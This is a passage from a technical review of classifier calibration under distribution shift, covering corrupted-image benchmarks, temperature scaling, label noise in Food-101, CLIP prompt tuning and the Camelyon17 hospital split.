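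Newer pretrained networks can be underconfident on clean images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three of them (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet and ImageNet-C. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of clean images correctly, with an ECE of 9.4%. Because it was underconfident, its mean confidence was probably around 77%. As the corruption got more severe, ECE rose as usual for the older networks but fell for the newer ones.

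The lower ECE on corrupted images is less impressive than it sounds, because ECE can fall even when the network's confidence doesn't change. If accuracy drops from 86% to 76% and confidence stays at 77%, ECE can fall from 9% to 1%. Hekler and colleagues give much the same explanation, that corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy and so partly offsets the network's initial underconfidence.

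Temperature scaling removes the offset. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images to 1.6% by raising the underconfident network's confidence. On EVA, the same procedure made ECE 1.8 points worse than no scaling at severity 4 and 3.4 points worse at severity 5.

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images does little for a network that is already nearly calibrated on them. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained linear classifiers on top of 16 frozen encoders (networks that turn an image into features) to classify satellite and aerial pictures. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. ECE on clean images averaged under 4%. Under cloud at severity 3 of 5, encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery had an ECE of 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after. For encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, ECE went from 24.1%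 to 25.1%. The classifiers had very little miscalibration to correct on the 400 clean images used for the fit, so the temperatures were presumably close to 1.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried ensembles, with modest success. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 2.6 points at cloud severity 3 but raised it by 2.7 points at severity 5. Their ensemble members share one frozen encoder and differ only in the last layer, so their predictions can differ in fewer ways than those of ten separately trained networks. The weak results of the last-layer methods in the table above fit this explanation. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which builds uncertainty into the classifier, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

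Another remedy is to give each image its own temperature. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, compute it as

S(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗ sₗ(x)

where sₗ(x) is the distance, in layer l of the network, from the image to its k-th nearest training image (k is 50 for CIFAR-10). The weights wₗ can't be negative, so an image far from the training data gets a higher temperature and a lower confidence. The fit needs only clean images. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, with clean images included, adding this step before temperature scaling lowered ECE from 6.6% to 4.8% for a DenseNet on ImageNet, but only from 5.0% to 4.5% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. For a vision transformer, temperature scaling alone had raised ECE from 3.8% to 4.2%, and the extra step merely brought it back to 3.8%.

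It is not clear why the newer networks are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues suspect their training, particularly pretraining on very large collections, but the ViT in the older group was also pretrained this way. They tested six networks and did not vary one factor at a time. When they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on corrupted versions, ECE rose with the error rate, as it does for older networks. The falling ECE on ImageNet-C therefore cannot be used to predict how the same architecture will behave on another dataset.

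### Calibration images that come back corrupted

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation images, and researchers often take their calibration set from those same images. If they fit a temperature on 5,000 of them and then test on all of ImageNet-C, the test set includes every corrupted version of those 5,000 images, whose labels have already influenced the confidences being tested. The same happens on CIFAR-10-C if the calibration images come from the CIFAR-10 test set.

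Hekler and colleagues randomly split the 50,000 validation images, using 90% for testing and 10% for calibration, and exclude the calibration images from all 95 corrupted versions they use. Ovadia and colleagues don't need this exclusion because they take 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from the training set, which has no corrupted copies in CIFAR-10-C.

Neither study measured the effect of the leak. It is probably very small when only a temperature is fitted, because a single parameter can't fit 5,000 individual labels. It could be larger for flexible corrections such as splines, which Hekler and colleagues also test. Excluding the images takes almost no effort, so there is no good reason to skip it.

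### Corruptions that the method has already met

The second kind of overlap is in the corruptions rather than the photographs. A network trained on images with Gaussian noise will do well on the Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, but that result is little evidence of how it will handle frost. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not improve performance on other blurs. They discourage training on the test corruptions, ask researchers who do so to report it, and provide the four extra corruptions for choosing settings. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, so the boundary between acceptable and discouraged training is somewhat unclear.

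Later researchers often ignore the separation between the 15 main corruption types and the four extra ones. Hekler and colleagues test on 19 types, which matches the full set. Ovadia and colleagues test on 16, including Gaussian blur, which is one of the extras. A researcher who tests on all 19 has none left for tuning.

Some methods deliberately use corrupted images for calibration. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) calibrates on the clean calibration set together with five pixelated copies of it, at increasing strength. It leaves pixelation out of the test, and the results hardly changed when another corruption took its place. This is a fair but incomplete way to handle the overlap, because the method uses five strengths to match CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, so its design still draws on knowledge of the test. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) tunes label smoothing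 on randomly corrupted validation images and then tests on 22 of the 95 combinations of corruption and severity. It acknowledges that the benefit probably depends on whether the corruptions in training are about as strong as those in the test. Someone deploying a classifier usually doesn't know how strong the corruptions will be.

### Severity levels and averages

Severity levels are not equivalent across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. When they report accuracy, they correct for this by dividing a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network. The calibration studies above report ECE without this correction.

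In the satellite study, mean accuracy at severity 3 was 66% under motion blur, 34% under cloud and 15% under sensor noise. The best-calibrated encoder also changed with the corruption. Swin-T had an ECE of 9% under both cloud and motion blur, which was the lowest under cloud but only average under motion blur, where a large vision transformer had 4%. The same corruption at the same severity can also vary between datasets. Lehmann and colleagues set the opacity of the clouds separately for each dataset, and a nine-pixel blur covers more ground in a coarse satellite image than in a detailed one. Plotting ECE against the network's accuracy on each corrupted version would let the reader compare corruptions that reduce accuracy equally.

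Most papers instead average over the corruptions, which can hide very poor calibration on some of them. For temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, the quartiles above range from 2.2% to 18.0%. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that keeps a network's predictions close to those it made early in training. On clean CIFAR-10, the method had the lowest ECE of 13 methods, 0.5%, compared with 3.4% for standard training. On CIFAR-10-C, the paper reports that its ECE was lower than that of most other methods, but it plots only one ECE per severity level, so readers can't tell whether the method fails on particular corruptions, such as noise or fog.

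Computing ECE separately for each corruption and then averaging, as Tomani and colleagues do, is safer than pooling the images from all corruptions first. In a pooled set, underconfidence on brightened images can cancel overconfidence on noisy ones, as can happen with known classes and outliers in CIFAR-8-2.

Either way, every corruption gets the same weight. When Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness formally, they weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world:

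robustness = E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here f is the classifier, c a corruption drawn with its real frequency, x an image and y its label. These frequencies are generally unknown, and they differ between images from a car, a phone and a microscope. The benchmark weights all corruptions equally, as if zoom blur were as common as poor light. A user whose camera will be outdoors in winter should look at the results for snow, frost and fog separately.

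### Damage that removes the evidence

Hendrycks and Dietterich say their corruptions range "from negligible to pulverizing". The strongest can make an image unrecognizable to anyone, even though its label is still correct. In the satellite study, accuracy fell to 8% under the heaviest sensor noise, close to chance.

If corruption removes all trace of the object from a CIFAR-10 image, the calibrated prediction is uniform, as it is for the outliers in CIFAR-8-2. Severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C therefore test whether a network reduces its confidence when the object is unrecognizable, while mild ones test whether it makes small, correct adjustments. A network can do well on one test and badly on the other, and an average over severities combines the two results.

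Corrupting an image can also make its label wrong. For one of the satellite datasets, the network has to mark which pixels show cloud. Adding synthetic clouds would have changed the right answer, so Lehmann and colleagues left cloud out of that part of their study. The labels in CIFAR-10-C stay correct, but one could test how often the class is still recognisable by showing a small sample of severely corrupted images to people who have not seen the originals.

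### Synthetic and natural shifts

CIFAR-10-C would be most useful if calibration on it predicted calibration on photographs that differ from the training data for ordinary reasons. Among test sets of such photographs, CIFAR-10.1 has the mildest shift. It contains about 2,000 new images of the same ten classes, taken from Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes how the images were collected to match the original mix of subclasses. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) explains that Tiny Images has more detailed labels than CIFAR-10, which helps keep the two test sets alike.

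Even so, VGG and ResNet networks fell from 93% accuracy to about 85% on the new images, which have no added noise or blur. The ranking of the 30 models hardly changed. If such a network had been calibrated on the old images and kept its mean confidence at 93%, its ECE on the new ones would be at least 8%. The study measured only accuracy, so the actual ECE could be smaller. With about 2,000 images, the set is also too small for fine comparisons of calibration.

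Hekler and colleagues also tested their six networks on ImageNet-V2, 10,000 new images collected by the original ImageNet procedure. Compared with the ordinary test images, ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher for the older networks and 2.2 to 3.7 points lower for the newer ones. ECE had changed in the same directions on ImageNet-C, so the results on corrupted copies did predict whether a given network's ECE would rise or fall under a mild natural shift.

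They were less useful for predicting when temperature scaling stops helping. For EVA, temperature scaling already raised ECE on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, it helped on ImageNet-V2 but hurt on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 difficult natural photographs. ImageNet-A is also poorly suited to comparing architectures, because its makers chose images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, which partly explains a ResNet's poor calibration on it.

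Results on synthetic and natural shifts disagree most clearly for augmentation methods. One such method, AugMix, trains a network on blends of randomly altered copies of each image. According to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), methods like this do well on synthetic corruptions but poorly on WILDS, a group of datasets with real shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. This is probably because the random alterations resemble the programmed corruptions in CIFAR-10-C more than they resemble a change of stain or scanner. The paper proposes a rival method, which could bias the comparison, but the result is still a good reason to test on natural shifts directly, as Roschewitz and colleagues do.

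Synthetic corruption can also be much harsher than what users will encounter. In the satellite study, cloud at severity 3 lowered accuracy from 84% to 34%. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark with real changes of region, sensor and season, on which similar encoders lost only about 15 to 20 percent.

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) creates harsher shifts by learning them instead of writing them by hand. Every model it tested had a far higher ECE on the learned shifts than on ImageNet-C at severity 5. ECE was also higher than on ImageNet-V2 and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs picked for their difficulty. Such harsh shifts help find a network's limits and make good methods easier to tell apart. But because they produce higher ECE than even difficult natural photographs, they are a poor way to estimate how badly calibrated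 a network will be in ordinary use.

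## Food-101: noisy training labels and a checked test set

Food-101 has natural flaws in its training images, unlike CIFAR-10-C, where software adds flaws only to the test images. Bossard, Guillaumin and Van Gool (2014) collected the dataset's 101,000 photographs from foodspotting.com, where people uploaded pictures of their meals and named the dishes. They chose the 101 most popular and consistently named dishes, such as risotto, paella and onion rings, and randomly sampled 750 training images of each, which they did not clean. They also collected 250 test images of each dish and cleaned these by hand, for a total of 75,750 training images and 25,250 test images.

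The noise in the training images is mostly intense colours and sometimes wrong labels. Bossard and colleagues left it in on purpose because they believe computer vision must cope with weakly labelled data to recognise many more classes. Intense colours only change how a dish looks, but a mislabelled photograph may show another of the 101 dishes or an outlier.

Han and colleagues use these naturally occurring flaws as hard cases, whereas the hard cases in CIFAR-8-2 come from randomly relabelled classes. They treat the whole Food-101 test set as in-distribution data, so there is no hard set. A high ECE on the test set means that a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs of food. It doesn't measure calibration on outliers.

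Checking test labels is valuable because label errors can change which model looks better. According to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a small VGG network overtakes a larger one on CIFAR-10 with corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled test images rises by just 5%. But cleaning can also bias a test set, and Bossard and colleagues don't give their criteria for it in their description of the dataset. If they also removed photographs that were correctly labelled but hard to recognise, a network would be more accurate on the test set than on new uploads, and it would look less overconfident than it is.

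### What wrong training labels do to confidence

Suppose a share ρ of the training labels is wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other dishes. Take a group of similar pictures that show risotto with probability c. The probability that such a picture has the label "risotto" is

q = (1 − ρ)c + ρ(1 − c) / (K − 1)

where K is 101, the number of dishes. A network that learns the label frequencies gives these pictures a confidence of q. With c = 0.9 and a tenth of the labels wrong, q is about 0.81. The network still predicts "risotto" and is right 90% of the time on clean test images, so it is underconfident by 9 points. Its accuracy does not suffer, because random errors spread so thinly over the other 100 dishes that none of them overtakes the right one.

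If a network memorises the wrong labels instead, training does not push it to lower its confidence overall, and the memorised errors make it less accurate. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) added random errors to 40% of the Food-101 training labels and trained a vision transformer for 40 epochs, by which time it reproduced almost all of its training labels. The network classified 69.1% of the test images correctly. After they removed the labels their method flagged as wrong and retrained the network, its accuracy was 86.3%. They did not measure confidence, but if the first network's mean confidence was 85%, it was overconfident by about 16 points.

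The same network can go through both stages. Li and colleagues trained a network on the noisiest labels of CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. After two epochs, its predictions differed from 39.5% of the training labels. The true share of wrong labels was 39.4%, so the network had hardly begun to memorise them. After 40 epochs, its predictions differed from only 0.6% of the labels. Between these points, underconfidence from the noisy label frequencies could cancel overconfidence from memorisation, so a low ECE on clean images does not prove that the noise did no harm.

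### Calibration images with wrong labels

Food-101 has no separate calibration set. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 75,750 images as "train" and 25,250 as "validation". The checked test set is also 25,250 images, so someone who tunes a model on "validation" and then reports results on the test images is probably using the same images twice.

Fitting a temperature on held-out training images instead means fitting it to noisy labels. Suppose again that a tenth of the labels are wrong at random. A network that is right on 90% of clean images will agree with only about 81% of the calibration labels, so temperature scaling lowers its mean confidence to roughly 81%. ECE is then very low on the calibration images, but the network is underconfident by about 9 points on the clean test images. This would happen even if the network was perfectly calibrated before the fit.

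Results on CIFAR-10 support the first step of this calculation. Li and colleagues compared networks' predictions with the noisy labels of held-out images. The disagreement rate was only 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points above the noise rate, so most disagreements were due to wrong labels.

The error goes in the opposite direction if the calibration images were also used for training. A network that has memorised their labels appears to be right nearly every time, so the fit raises its confidence. It is safer to move some checked images from the test set to the calibration set. Moving 5,000 leaves 20,250 for testing, enough to keep the sampling error of an accuracy near 90% at about 0.2 points.

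### Results for training methods

Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, with nine methods. The table shows seven of them. The first three columns of results come from training with simple crops and flips, and the last comes from training with stronger augmentation.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | ECE, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.0% | 4.82% | 0.219 | 2.37% |
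| Label smoothing | 85.0% | 10.49% | 0.234 | 19.70% |
| Focal loss | 85.4% | 1.32% | 0.211 | 3.62% |
| Dual focal loss | 85.5% | 0.80% | 0.208 | 1.29% |
| Inverse focal loss | 86.5% | 7.64% | 0.213 | 5.05% |
| High-loss images dropped | 85.4% | 6.24% | 0.219 | 3.04% |
| Dynamic regularization | 86.5% | 3.66% | 0.200 | 2.17% |

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each image by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the given label. With γ = 2, an image with p = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.0025 and one with p = 0.05 gets a weight of 0.90, so becoming more confident on easy images reduces the loss very little. Dual focal loss also considers the strongest competing class, and it had the lowest ECE under both kinds of augmentation. Dynamic regularization, Han and colleagues' own method, had the lowest Brier score, probably in part because it was one point more accurate than dual focal loss.

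Label smoothing did worst, and some of its calibration error must come from underconfidence. Under strong augmentation, it reached 87.3% accuracy with an ECE of 19.70%. If that error came from overconfidence alone, mean confidence would be 107%, which is impossible. If the network was underconfident throughout, mean confidence was about 68%. Label smoothing and label noise both lower the average training target for the correct dish. With a tenth of the labels wrong and a smoothing strength of 0.1, that target is about 0.81.

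Stronger augmentation raised ECE for label smoothing and for all versions of focal loss that restrain confidence on easy images. It lowered ECE for standard training and inverse focal loss. This would make sense if stronger augmentation lowers confidence relative to accuracy, which helps an overconfident network and harms an underconfident one. One exception was the direct penalty on confident predictions that Han and colleagues also tried, whose ECE fell from 8.12% to 5.87%.

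The comparison shows which methods were well calibrated after training on Food-101, but it can't show how much of the remaining calibration error is due to label noise, because networks trained on perfect labels can also be miscalibrated. Measuring the effect of label noise would require cleaning the training labels and training the same network again.

Dropping the high-loss images comes closest to testing whether wrong labels caused most of the miscalibration. If they did, ECE should have fallen, but under simple augmentation it rose from 4.82% to 6.24%. However, a high loss is an unreliable sign of a wrong label. When Li and colleagues removed the highest-loss images from their Food-101 set with 40% added noise, 27% of the removed images had labels they counted as correct. At a lower noise rate, that share would probably be larger, and the method would mostly discard difficult photographs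 with correct labels.

The accuracy results weakly suggest that the label noise matters. Inverse focal loss and dynamic regularization both reduce the influence of labels to which the network assigns low probability, and under simple augmentation both were 1.5 points more accurate than standard training. But dropping high-loss images gained only 0.4 points, and under strong augmentation dynamic regularization had no meaningful advantage in accuracy.

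### How many labels are wrong?

Bossard and colleagues give no noise rate for Food-101, and neither do the studies of calibration and label noise discussed here. Some researchers even treat the training set as clean. *Product Image Recognition with Guidance Learning and Noisy Supervision* (2019) uses it as the clean part of its training data, alongside noisier photographs from the web. Li and colleagues treat its original labels as correct when they add label errors of their own.

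Their results allow a rough guess at the noise rate of the original labels. Their method flagged 40.2% of the training labels, and they had changed 92.7% of those themselves. The remaining flags cover about 3% of the training set, compared with less than 1% for CIFAR-100 by the same calculation. Some of these extra flags on Food-101 may be original labelling errors, but others are probably correct labels on dishes that look alike, so the 3% is not a measured noise rate.

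The noise rate of about 20% given in many papers is for another dataset, Food-101N. *CleanNet* (2017) introduced it to study training with wrong labels. Its makers collected about 310,000 images of Food-101's dishes from Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor, and avoided foodspotting.com, that dataset's source. Microsoft's web page for Food-101N, *Food 101N*, puts the noise rate at about 20%. People checked the labels of 52,868 training images, and Li and colleagues found that 18.4% of these labels were wrong. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) gives the same figure.

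Each of these checks records only whether the label is right, not what the picture shows, so the share of outliers is unknown even though the share of wrong labels is known. *Ensemble Learning with Manifold-Based Data Splitting for Noisy Label Correction* (2021) describes three kinds of error in the dataset: pictures that are easily confused with another dish, pictures with several dishes, and anomalies. The appropriate confidence depends on the kind of error. A model should be highly confident in "waffles" for a picture of waffles labelled "pancakes", but it might reasonably assign half its confidence to each if the picture shows both.

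Food-101 and Food-101N are easy to mix up because researchers use the checked Food-101 test set to evaluate models trained on Food-101N. *Whisking Away Errors*, a blog post by the company Cleanlab about its data-cleaning software, names Food-101N but describes a dataset of 101,000 images, the size of Food-101. It reports thousands of label errors, outliers, ambiguous images and near duplicates, but the company's own software flagged them.

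An automatic method can also estimate the number of wrong labels accurately while flagging many correct ones. Confident learning, a common method, trains several networks on different parts of the data and flags labels that get a low probability from a network that did not train on them. On the checked part of Food-101N, Li and colleagues found that it flagged 19.8% of the labels in a sample where 19.2% were wrong, but only 46% of the flagged labels were wrong. To measure the noise in Food-101 properly, people would need to check a random sample of its labels. With 1,000 images and a true rate of 5%, the estimate would be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate in 95% of samples.

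### Known error rates and human disagreement

CIFAR-10N is better suited to measuring the effect of natural label noise on calibration. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 training image, and the dataset provides three versions of the resulting labels. The majority-vote labels are wrong for 9.0% of the images, and the labels that use one person's answer per image are wrong for 17.2%. The third version uses a wrong answer wherever any of the three people gave one, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong. Since CIFAR-10 also has its original labels, researchers can train the same network with and without the errors and compare ECE on clean test images. Li and colleagues found that a vision transformer's test accuracy was 94.6% with the majority-vote labels, 91.0% with the single answers and 72.1% with the third version, but they did not report ECE.

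Human errors are not spread evenly, although the worked example above assumes they are. In the corresponding version of CIFAR-100, 35% of the wrong labels name a class from the same group of five related classes as the right one, compared with about 4% if the errors were random. Suppose that 30% of the carrot cakes in Food-101 were labeled "cheesecake" and all other labels were right. A network that learned these frequencies would be underconfident by about 30 points on carrot cake. This would show up in ECE computed separately for each dish, but would add only 0.3 points to ECE over all 101 dishes.

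Sometimes people disagree because the picture is unclear. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. When Li and colleagues drew one of these labels at random for each image, 5.1% were wrong. About 62% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones were on images where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class. If 60% of people see a cat in a blurry picture and 40% see a dog, one could argue that the ideal prediction is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, even if the animal was certainly a cat.

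Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how far ordinary temperature scaling falls short of this ideal. Dogah fitted one temperature on ordinary labels and another on the human label distributions for half of CIFAR-10H, then tested both on the other half. The second temperature was 1.26 to 1.32 times as high, so matching people required lower confidence. Using the second temperature improved the Brier score against the human distributions by only 0.002 to 0.003, for example from 0.139 to 0.136 for a ResNet-50. On sentence pairs whose meaning people often dispute, the improvement was 0.045 to 0.134.

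Some improvement was almost certain, because Dogah chose the second temperature to minimise the same Brier score on similar images. He fitted the first by minimising NLL, so part of the small difference may come from the choice of loss. Ignoring human disagreement therefore seems to worsen the Brier score only slightly for clear photographs of common objects. Food photographs may be more ambiguous, since a plate can hold two dishes, but Food-101 has only one label per image, so we can't use it to test whether disagreement matters more for food.

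### Tuning on some dishes and testing on others

More recent work uses Food-101 with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can classify dishes without any training on Food-101. It compares a photograph with one phrase for each dish, such as "a photo of a waffle", and turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. Prompt tuning replaces the fixed words before the dish's name with a few learned vectors and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

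In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) test calibration after prompt tuning on eleven datasets, including Food-101. They tune on a subset of the classes, called the base classes, with 16 labelled images per class, and measure ECE separately on the base classes and the new ones. In the usual protocol, each group contains about half of the classes. A new dish is not an outlier here, because its name is among the possible answers and the model can classify it correctly. The dish is also new only to the tuning, since CLIP was very probably trained on captioned photographs of it.

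Across the datasets, Sharifdeen and colleagues found that prompt tuning left CLIP underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. A single temperature can't correct both errors. Fitting it on base dishes will raise confidence on all dishes and worsen the overconfidence on new ones.

Their remedy adds two terms to the training loss. The first is based on the margin, the gap between the logit of the right class and the highest other logit:

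L_margin = −α × mean(m) + β × variance(m)

where m is the margin of each image in the batch, and α and β are positive weights. It favours margins that are large but similar across images, which counters underconfidence on the base classes. Used alone, it can increase ECE on new classes, because the tuned model may also favour a wrong answer by a larger margin. The second term therefore keeps the mean and covariance of CLIP's internal representations of the class names close to their values before tuning. Food-101 is among the datasets where Sharifdeen and colleagues report the clearest reduction in ECE on base classes.

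Wrong labels matter here as well, because with only 16 images per dish, each wrong label affects a sixteenth of the dish's examples. If 5% of the Food-101 training labels were wrong, a random draw of 16 images per dish would include at least one wrong label for about 56% of the dishes. Two methods tuned on different draws could differ in ECE partly for this reason, so a fair comparison should use the same images for both and repeat the test over several draws.

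## Camelyon17: testing on a hospital left out of training

In Camelyon17, a classifier trains on tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on how well it recognises tumours on slides from another, whereas Food-101 takes its training and test photographs from the same website. The two classes, tumour and normal, stay the same, but the tissue looks different, mainly because hospitals stain their slides differently. This kind of shift can occur whenever a new hospital adopts a classifier, unlike the shift in CIFAR-10-C, which is created by a program.

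Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built the best-known version of the dataset for *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. They included only datasets where the shift causes a large drop in accuracy for models trained in the standard way, so we can't use Camelyon17 to estimate how often a change of hospital causes such a drop.

### From slides to patches

The slides come from the Camelyon17 challenge, a competition to determine how far breast cancer had spread to patients' lymph nodes. It supplied 1,000 slides from five Dutch hospitals, but only 50 of them, ten per hospital, have tumour outlines drawn by pathologists. WILDS uses these 50 and turns them into small images as follows:

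1. Reduce each slide to a quarter of its full width and height, so that a pixel covers about a thousandth of a millimetre.
2. Cut the slide into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time. Neighbouring patches overlap, but their central squares of 32 by 32 pixels don't.
3. Label a patch "tumour" if its central square contains at least one tumour pixel. Label it "normal" if the square contains no tumour and at least 20% normal tissue. Discard the rest, which show mostly empty background.
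4. Keep nearly all the tumour patches and draw normal patches at random, so that each hospital has equal numbers of both in each part of the split.

The hospitals then determine the split:

| Part | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation at a new hospital | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
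| Test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most distinctive. A high calibration error there is therefore a poor estimate of the error at an average new hospital.

### Accuracy at the new hospitals

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network ten times, each with a different random seed. They also trained it ten times with each of three methods that use the hospital labels to learn features that carry over to new hospitals. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the mean and covariance of the network's features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between hospitals. Group DRO minimises the loss at the hospital where it is highest. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation over the ten seeds in brackets.

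| Training | Fifth hospital | Fourth hospital | In-distribution validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3% (6.4) | 84.9% (3.1) | 93.2% (5.2) |
| Group DRO | 68.4% (7.3) | 85.5% (2.2) | 93.7% (5.2) |
| IRM | 64.2% (8.1) | 86.2% (1.4) | 91.6% (7.7) |
| CORAL | 59.5% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 95.4% (3.6) |

None of the three methods beat standard training at the fifth hospital. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) also trained a DenseNet-121 the standard way and got similar results. The model reached 96.6% in-distribution but 78.7% and 67.3% at two held-out hospitals.

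Accuracy at the fifth hospital varies greatly between networks that differ only in their random seed. It varies less at the fourth hospital, partly because Koh and colleagues stopped each training run when accuracy there was highest. High accuracy at the fourth hospital therefore does not reliably predict high accuracy at the fifth.

Calibration error must vary too, unless confidence happens to rise and fall with accuracy. If two networks trained the same way both have a mean confidence of 90% at the fifth hospital, but one is right 77% of the time and the other 64%, the first is overconfident by 13 points and the second by 26. Koh and colleagues therefore ask for ten seeds on this dataset instead of the usual three. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the standard error of the mean is 3.7 points for three runs and 2.0 for ten.

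### Validation patches that overlap training patches

The in-distribution figures are too optimistic because the validation patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. WILDS appears to have assigned patches at random, with about nine in ten going to training. Adjacent patches share two thirds of their pixels. A validation patch from the middle of a tumour has four such neighbours, so at least one of them is almost certainly in the training set. Normal patches overlap less because WILDS keeps only a random selection of them.

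A slide's colour can also predict the label. WILDS balances the classes within each hospital, but a single slide can be very unbalanced, since one with a large tumour supplies many tumour patches. A network could learn that patches of that slide's shade usually show tumour, which would help on validation patches from the same slide but not on patches from other slides.

The fall from 93.2% to 70.3% therefore overstates the effect of changing hospitals. A fairer baseline would hold out whole slides, for instance by training on eight slides from each hospital and testing on the other two. WILDS has no in-distribution test set for Camelyon17 because, as Koh and colleagues explain, nobody in practice would have labels for only a random selection of the patches on a slide.

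There is still good evidence that the change of hospital matters. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. That slide added only about 5,100 patches to more than 300,000. If the tissue from the fifth hospital were simply harder to classify, so few patches should not have helped this much.

For calibration, the overlap matters most when someone fits a temperature on the in-distribution patches. The network is right on about 93% of them, so the fit sets its mean confidence to roughly 93%. If confidence stays there at the fifth hospital, where accuracy is 70%, the network is overconfident by 23 points. Fitting on the fourth hospital instead would lower mean confidence to about 85%, leaving the network overconfident by 15 points under the same assumption. The improvement depends on how closely the fourth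 hospital resembles the fifth.

### How much information ten slides hold

The test set has 85,054 patches, which would normally make the sampling error of an accuracy or an ECE negligible. But patches from one slide share the same patient, stain and scanner. If the network misjudges one of them, it is more likely to misjudge the others, so each additional patch adds less information than an independent image would. For slides with equal numbers of patches, the effective sample size is

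n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of patches, m the number per slide, and ρ the correlation between the results (right or wrong) on two patches from the same slide.

If ρ is 0.05 and each slide has about 8,505 patches, the denominator is about 426, so the 85,054 patches carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. The standard error of an accuracy of 70% is then 3.2 percentage points instead of 0.16, and a 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%.

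The value ρ = 0.05 is a fairly modest assumption. At 70% accuracy, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points in accuracy across slides. The effective sample size is about 990 with ρ = 0.01 and 50 with ρ = 0.2.

Cutting more patches from the same slides barely increases the effective sample size. As m grows, the effective size approaches the number of slides divided by ρ, which is 200 for ten slides and ρ = 0.05. The fourth and fifth hospitals each have ten slides. At this ρ, the fourth hospital's 34,904 patches are equivalent to about 199 independent ones, and the fifth hospital's 85,054 patches are equivalent to almost the same number.

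The effective sample size is even smaller when slides contribute unequal numbers of patches. If one slide supplied half of the test patches and the other nine shared the rest equally, it would fall from 200 to about 72. Patches in WILDS are spread unevenly because slides with larger tumours contribute more of them.

ECE has the same problem as accuracy. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10% when they used fewer than 500 independent images. Clustered patches don't behave exactly like a small independent sample, but an ECE of 5% from ten slides is clearly much less certain than one from the same number of independent patches. Comparisons between two methods are somewhat more precise because both are tested on the same slides, so a difficult slide affects both.

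Resampling whole slides gives a better error estimate. This means drawing ten slides with replacement, computing ECE on all their patches, and repeating the process many times. The interval is rough with only ten slides, so it also helps to report ECE for each slide.

None of this accounts for the variation between hospitals. Standard training was 14.6 points more accurate at the fourth hospital than at the fifth, and even with more slides from the fifth, we would not know what to expect at a sixth. Holding out each of the five hospitals in turn for testing would at least give five results, though they would not be fully independent, because any two of the training sets would share hospitals.

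### Labels at the edge of a tumour

A patch is labelled "tumour" if even one of the 1,024 pixels in its central square is tumour, so the labels are sensitive to small errors in the pathologists' outlines. An error of a hundredth of a millimetre, or about ten pixels, can change the labels of many patches along the edge.

The share of patches this affects depends on the size of the tumour. The central squares are about 0.03 mm wide, so about 12% of the squares in a square tumour 1 mm across lie along its edge, compared with more than half in a tumour 0.2 mm across. Small tumours therefore have the least reliable labels, although they contribute few patches.

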